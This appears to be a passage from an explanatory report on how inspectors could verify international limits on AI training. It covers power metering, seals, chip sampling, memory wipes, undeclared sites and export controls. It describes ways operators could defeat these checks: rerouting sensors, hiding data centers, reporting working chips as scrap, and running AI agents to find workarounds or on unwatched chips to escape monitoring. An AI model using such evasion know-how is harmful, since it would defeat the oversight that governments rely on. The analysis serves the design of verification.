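An inspector can verify that a site is shut down much more reliably than she can verify what a working site is doing. Suppose a site uses 2 megawatts for lighting, security and a little cooling when its computers are off. Turning on 1,000 accelerators would add about 1.8 megawatts, nearly doubling the reading, and even 100 would add 9%. If the site were in full operation, the same 1,000 accelerators would add only 1%, which she could easily miss.

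The inspector can also check whether the racks are warm, by touch or with a thermal camera, and seal the main circuit breakers in the off position. A permanent meter would then show whether anyone had restored the power after she left, unless the operator brought in another supply. If the agreement requires owners to remove chips, empty racks show only that the chips have left this site. To account for them, she has to match their serial numbers to chips at another inspected site or watch workers destroy them.

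### Seals and sensors

Many of these checks depend on equipment, such as seals, that inspectors left on an earlier visit. The inspector compares each seal with a photograph of its unique markings and looks for cuts, glue or new screws. She can check a sample of the seals, as she did with the servers. If the operator had opened 1% of 12,500 sealed enclosures, checking 230 would give her a 90% chance of finding at least one of them, provided that opening an enclosure always left a mark she could recognize.

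An intact sensor may still be measuring the wrong thing. Without breaking the seal, an operator could reroute the power so that the probe surrounds a wire feeding another machine. An inspector can test for this by picking servers, asking the operator to run a known job on them, and watching whether the sensor responds. This check is the hardest to quantify because it depends on whether the seal's designers thought of the operator's method. Baker and colleagues list suitable tamper-proof enclosures for servers among the things engineers still have to design and manufacture.

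### Four questions a visit cannot answer

An inspector can't confirm which model is running by reading its name on a screen, because the operator controls the software that displays it. She would need a commitment to the model's weights made before the visit, and a way to check that the answers leaving the site came from those weights.

An inspector cannot tell from the racks whether a model's weights are changing. Sensors on the power supply may be able to detect this, although engineers have tested them on no more than eight chips at a time.

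The chips keep no trace of finished work, so an inspector can learn what ran last week only from records that someone began keeping before then.

No record can show what a data center will run tomorrow. An inspector in a nuclear plant cannot know its future use either, but she knows roughly how long the state would need to turn its uranium into a weapon. In a data center, the best substitute is to make a prohibited use slow to start, by removing cables or cutting off power, and to install an alarm that would alert governments in time to act.

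The table sets out the whole visit.

| Claim | What the visit shows | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| The declared chips are present | A sample of 230 servers gives a 90% chance of noticing if 1% are gone | Manufacturers' records, plus seals or cameras to stop later moves |
| The chips are of the declared type | Yes, in the servers she tests | Secure keys in the chips, to extend the check to all of them |
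| Power and cooling match the chips | An upper limit on computing, with an error of perhaps 5% | A permanent meter |
| Cables match the diagram | Yes, on the day, for the cables she checks | Seals or cameras on the connections |
| There are no hidden rooms | Probably, if she can go everywhere | Construction drawings and records of the power supply |
| The machines are off | Yes, with a small error | Sealed breakers and a permanent meter |
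| Chips have been removed | They have left this site | Proof of their destruction or new location |
| Seals and sensors are intact | Yes, for tampering that leaves marks or fails a test | Better enclosures and spare sensors |
| Only a permitted model is running | Only what the operator displays | A commitment to the weights, then recomputation or proofs |
| The weights are not changing | Nothing reliable | Power sensors, or network taps between chips |
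| Last week's work was permitted | Nothing reliable | Continuous records that the operator cannot alter |
| Tomorrow's work will be permitted | Nothing | Physical limits that take time to undo, and an alarm |

### Vouching for the instruments

Several groups of researchers have similarly concluded that inspectors should check the inventory and the instruments, and that the instruments should then be used to verify how the hardware is used. Wasil and colleagues want inspectors to confirm that a site follows any agreed hardware rules, such as a requirement that chips log their activity. Scher and Thiergart would have them count chips and set up cameras. Baker's plan for a mechanism built into the chips divides the work in the same way.

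IAEA inspectors also rely on seals, cameras and unattended detectors, but if a camera in a uranium store fails, they can weigh and sample the uranium again. In a data center, nobody can go back and measure the computing done during a week when a power sensor wasn't working.

Ordinary sensor breakdowns would do little harm. Suppose each of the 12,500 servers has one sensor, which fails once in ten years on average and takes a week to repair. About 24 servers would then be unmonitored at any time, for a total of around 32,000 chip-hours a week, while a run of 10²⁵ operations takes 6.9 million chip-hours. But if every sensor lost power at once, the operator could finish such a run in three days. Inspectors therefore need separate backup systems for the sensors, and the agreement has to state what happens if all the sensors fail at once. One strict option is to cut power to the chips until the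 sensors work again.

### Applying the visit to three rules

Inspectors can verify that a small site is complying with a cap on training by counting its chips, provided they also rule out a link to other sites. At the speed used here, one accelerator performs about 1.3 × 10²² operations a year, so a site with fewer than about 790 accelerators could not reach 10²⁵ operations in a year. At the example site, the count shows only that the operator could exceed the cap.

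Under a pause on training, an inspector can confirm compliance by seeing that the machines are off. If the machines are running to serve customers, an inspector without instruments can learn almost nothing about whether the facility is complying.

An inspector can only partly verify compliance with a duty to declare use. She can count the chips to confirm that the operator has 876 million chip-hours a year to account for, but she cannot confirm how the operator divided those hours between training and inference. If she missed 1,000 undeclared chips, they could supply another 8.8 million chip-hours a year, more than enough for one run of 10²⁵ operations.

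Researchers disagree about which rule governments should choose, partly because they weigh these gaps differently.

### Limiting the chips

Some researchers would base an agreement mainly on what inspectors can count. An early example of this approach, Wasil and colleagues' survey of ten verification methods, covered limits on the size of data centers as well as on training. Inspectors can check a size limit without knowing anything about the software.

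Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to postpone AI that far surpasses humans, perhaps for decades, and their plan is much stricter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would find existing AI chips, gather them in monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and would have to approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Customers could keep using existing models.

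Verification could start with the chips because they are expensive and specialized, and frontier training takes thousands of them. Scher and Thiergart say fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, and they think a registry could be ready in less than a year. Moving chips to fewer sites would also leave inspectors with fewer buildings to guard. Companies could still own their chips and use them remotely, as cloud computing customers already do.

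But at these thresholds, counting accelerators would not be enough for any large site that stayed open. The example site could perform 10²² operations in about four minutes and 10²⁴ in seven hours. Inspectors could be sure from the count alone that a site could not reach 10²⁴ in a year only if it had fewer than 80 accelerators. Scher and colleagues accept this and would also monitor what the chips are doing, beginning with whether they are training models or running existing ones. They would ban some AI research as well, and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers, because researchers can develop better algorithms with few or no chips.

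The thresholds may also become too loose. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the ban would have covered it. As methods improve, developers can train a model of the same ability with fewer operations, eventually fewer than 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues think their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they say that such advances could weaken it. They also acknowledge that it would limit useful AI capabilities, impose costs on industry and risk leaking sensitive information.

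### Permitting only verified inference

A second approach would let data centers stay open if their operators could prove that they were running only permitted models. In *Plan A*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Its verification plan begins with inference and adds verified training later. In a discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, one contributor also recommends starting with inference, and auditing finished models until tools for verifying training are ready.

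*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* lists several measures that are attractive because they might take only about a year to put in place. One is to wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, so that an operator secretly training a model would lose each new version before he could finish copying it to the servers that run it. Another is to recompute enough of the site's output to leave less than 0.01% of its capacity for smuggling out data. For a site that sent out 20 million tokens a second, that would leave room for 2,000 a second, and at that rate an operator would need about 16 years to smuggle out a trillion tokens of attempts for reinforcement learning.

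According to the essay, any one of these measures would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and a rough guess is that developers would need at least a year to get around it. The guess assumes that AI does not greatly accelerate research. This assumption is weak because a company could use its permitted inference to run AI agents that search for a workaround.

Memory wipes would also slow legitimate work. If inspectors required a wipe every five minutes, and a group of servers took 40 seconds to reload a trillion-parameter model after each one, the servers would spend about 13% of their time reloading. An inspector would have to confirm that the wiping equipment reached all the memory, including any storage drives inside the servers.

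In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) warns against putting all or most technical and political bets on inference-only verification. She does not consider it useless or want engineers to switch immediately to verifying training. But she notes that if they could verify training, an agreement could let some of it continue, whereas inference-only checks support a complete pause.

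Lifland gives another reason to be cautious about any rule that only delays training. Researchers would keep finding better methods during the delay, and companies could apply them all at once when it ended, causing a sudden jump in capabilities. Rivals could also steal the methods before then. If he is right, successfully verifying inference could make the end of a pause more dangerous than its beginning, unless governments also slowed the research.

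### Verifying training

The third approach is to let training continue within limits and check that companies respect them. A limit might cap the number of operations in a training run, or the share of a company's computing used for research that improves AI. This would leave room for small models, scientific work and safety research, so companies and governments might accept it for longer than they would accept a pause.

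It also requires the most capable instruments, because finding some training would no longer prove a violation. Inspectors would need to know how large each run was, whether several small runs were parts of a larger one, and perhaps what the company was training the model to do. Lui calls this "arguably more technically demanding" than verifying inference.

Lifland argues that nearly every plan short of switching the chips off requires verifying how companies use their computing power. A company could easily evade even a rule about safeguards, such as monitoring AI agents for misbehavior, by running the agents on chips that no auditor watches.

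All three approaches begin with the same inventory. A registry, sampled serial numbers and seals would help inspectors check a limit on chips immediately. Inspectors would also need them later to show that the verification of inference or training covered every chip, so it makes sense to build the inventory before the rules are settled. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* similarly recommends setting up an incomplete system early, with the legal powers to fill its gaps quickly once governments want to. If an agreement had to start today, a shutdown would be the only one of these options that inspectors could check with confidence at a large site.

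### Sites that nobody declared

An inspector learns nothing about a data center that is not on her list. Wasil and colleagues describe several ways to hide one. An operator could put the computers underground, pump their heat into a lake, place them beside a power station to disguise their electricity use, or buy the chips through shell companies.

Satellites are most useful for finding the largest sites. The Federation of American Scientists focused on data centers of at least 50–100 megawatts and noted that smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings with no clear visual signature. At the example site's power use, 50 megawatts would run about 27,000 accelerators, which could perform 10²⁶ operations in around 105 days. Scher and Thiergart think searching for buildings may work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, but they prefer to track chips from the factory. The world has tens of thousands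 of data centers, most of them without AI chips, and a lost chip looks much like other computer equipment.

Tracking the chips amounts to material accountancy. If manufacturers had sold 10 million accelerators and inspectors could account for 9.85 million, 150,000 would be missing. Those would be enough to fill one and a half sites like the example, although they might be scattered among many owners. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave 1.5% missing, the same share as here. Some missing chips would have broken and been scrapped, so owners would have to keep dead chips until an inspector had recorded them. Otherwise, an operator could report working chips as scrap and move them to a secret site.

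Finding the rest would be a job for intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which Scher and colleagues include in their plan. Inspectors also have no right to enter sites in countries that have not joined. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China stopped, developers elsewhere would catch up, probably in a couple of years.

### Trials so far

It is unclear whether anyone had carried out a trial inspection of a whole AI data center by December 2026. Amodo is building a pilot on a single rack, but it tests instruments rather than inspectors. In 2025, Baker and colleagues listed pilot programs and tests by skilled opponents among the work that remained.

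Enforcing export controls could give inspectors practice. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) must check whether advanced chips sold abroad stay with approved customers. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, considers on-site inspections effective but says BIS should reserve them for high-risk sales because they are so expensive. A customer could instead film a walk through the site under an auditor's live direction, though the customer might stage the scene or fake the video with AI. Chips could also reply to signals from servers in known places, and the delay would show roughly how far away the chips were. A suspicious result could then prompt a visit.

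These methods, which Avellar thinks BIS could introduce in about a year, mostly show where the chips are and who has them. To check what a customer uses the chips for, the seller would compare the customer's declaration with corporate records and other public information about its business. This might expose a company with no plausible need for the chips, but it would not show what the chips were computing.

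A full trial could first test whether inspectors can verify the number of servers. An operator would secretly remove 125 of 12,500 servers, and inspectors who did not know how many were missing would check 230 at random. If the method works as calculated, they should find at least one missing server in about nine trials out of ten. The operator could then put the servers back, start a training run and ask the inspectors to detect it.
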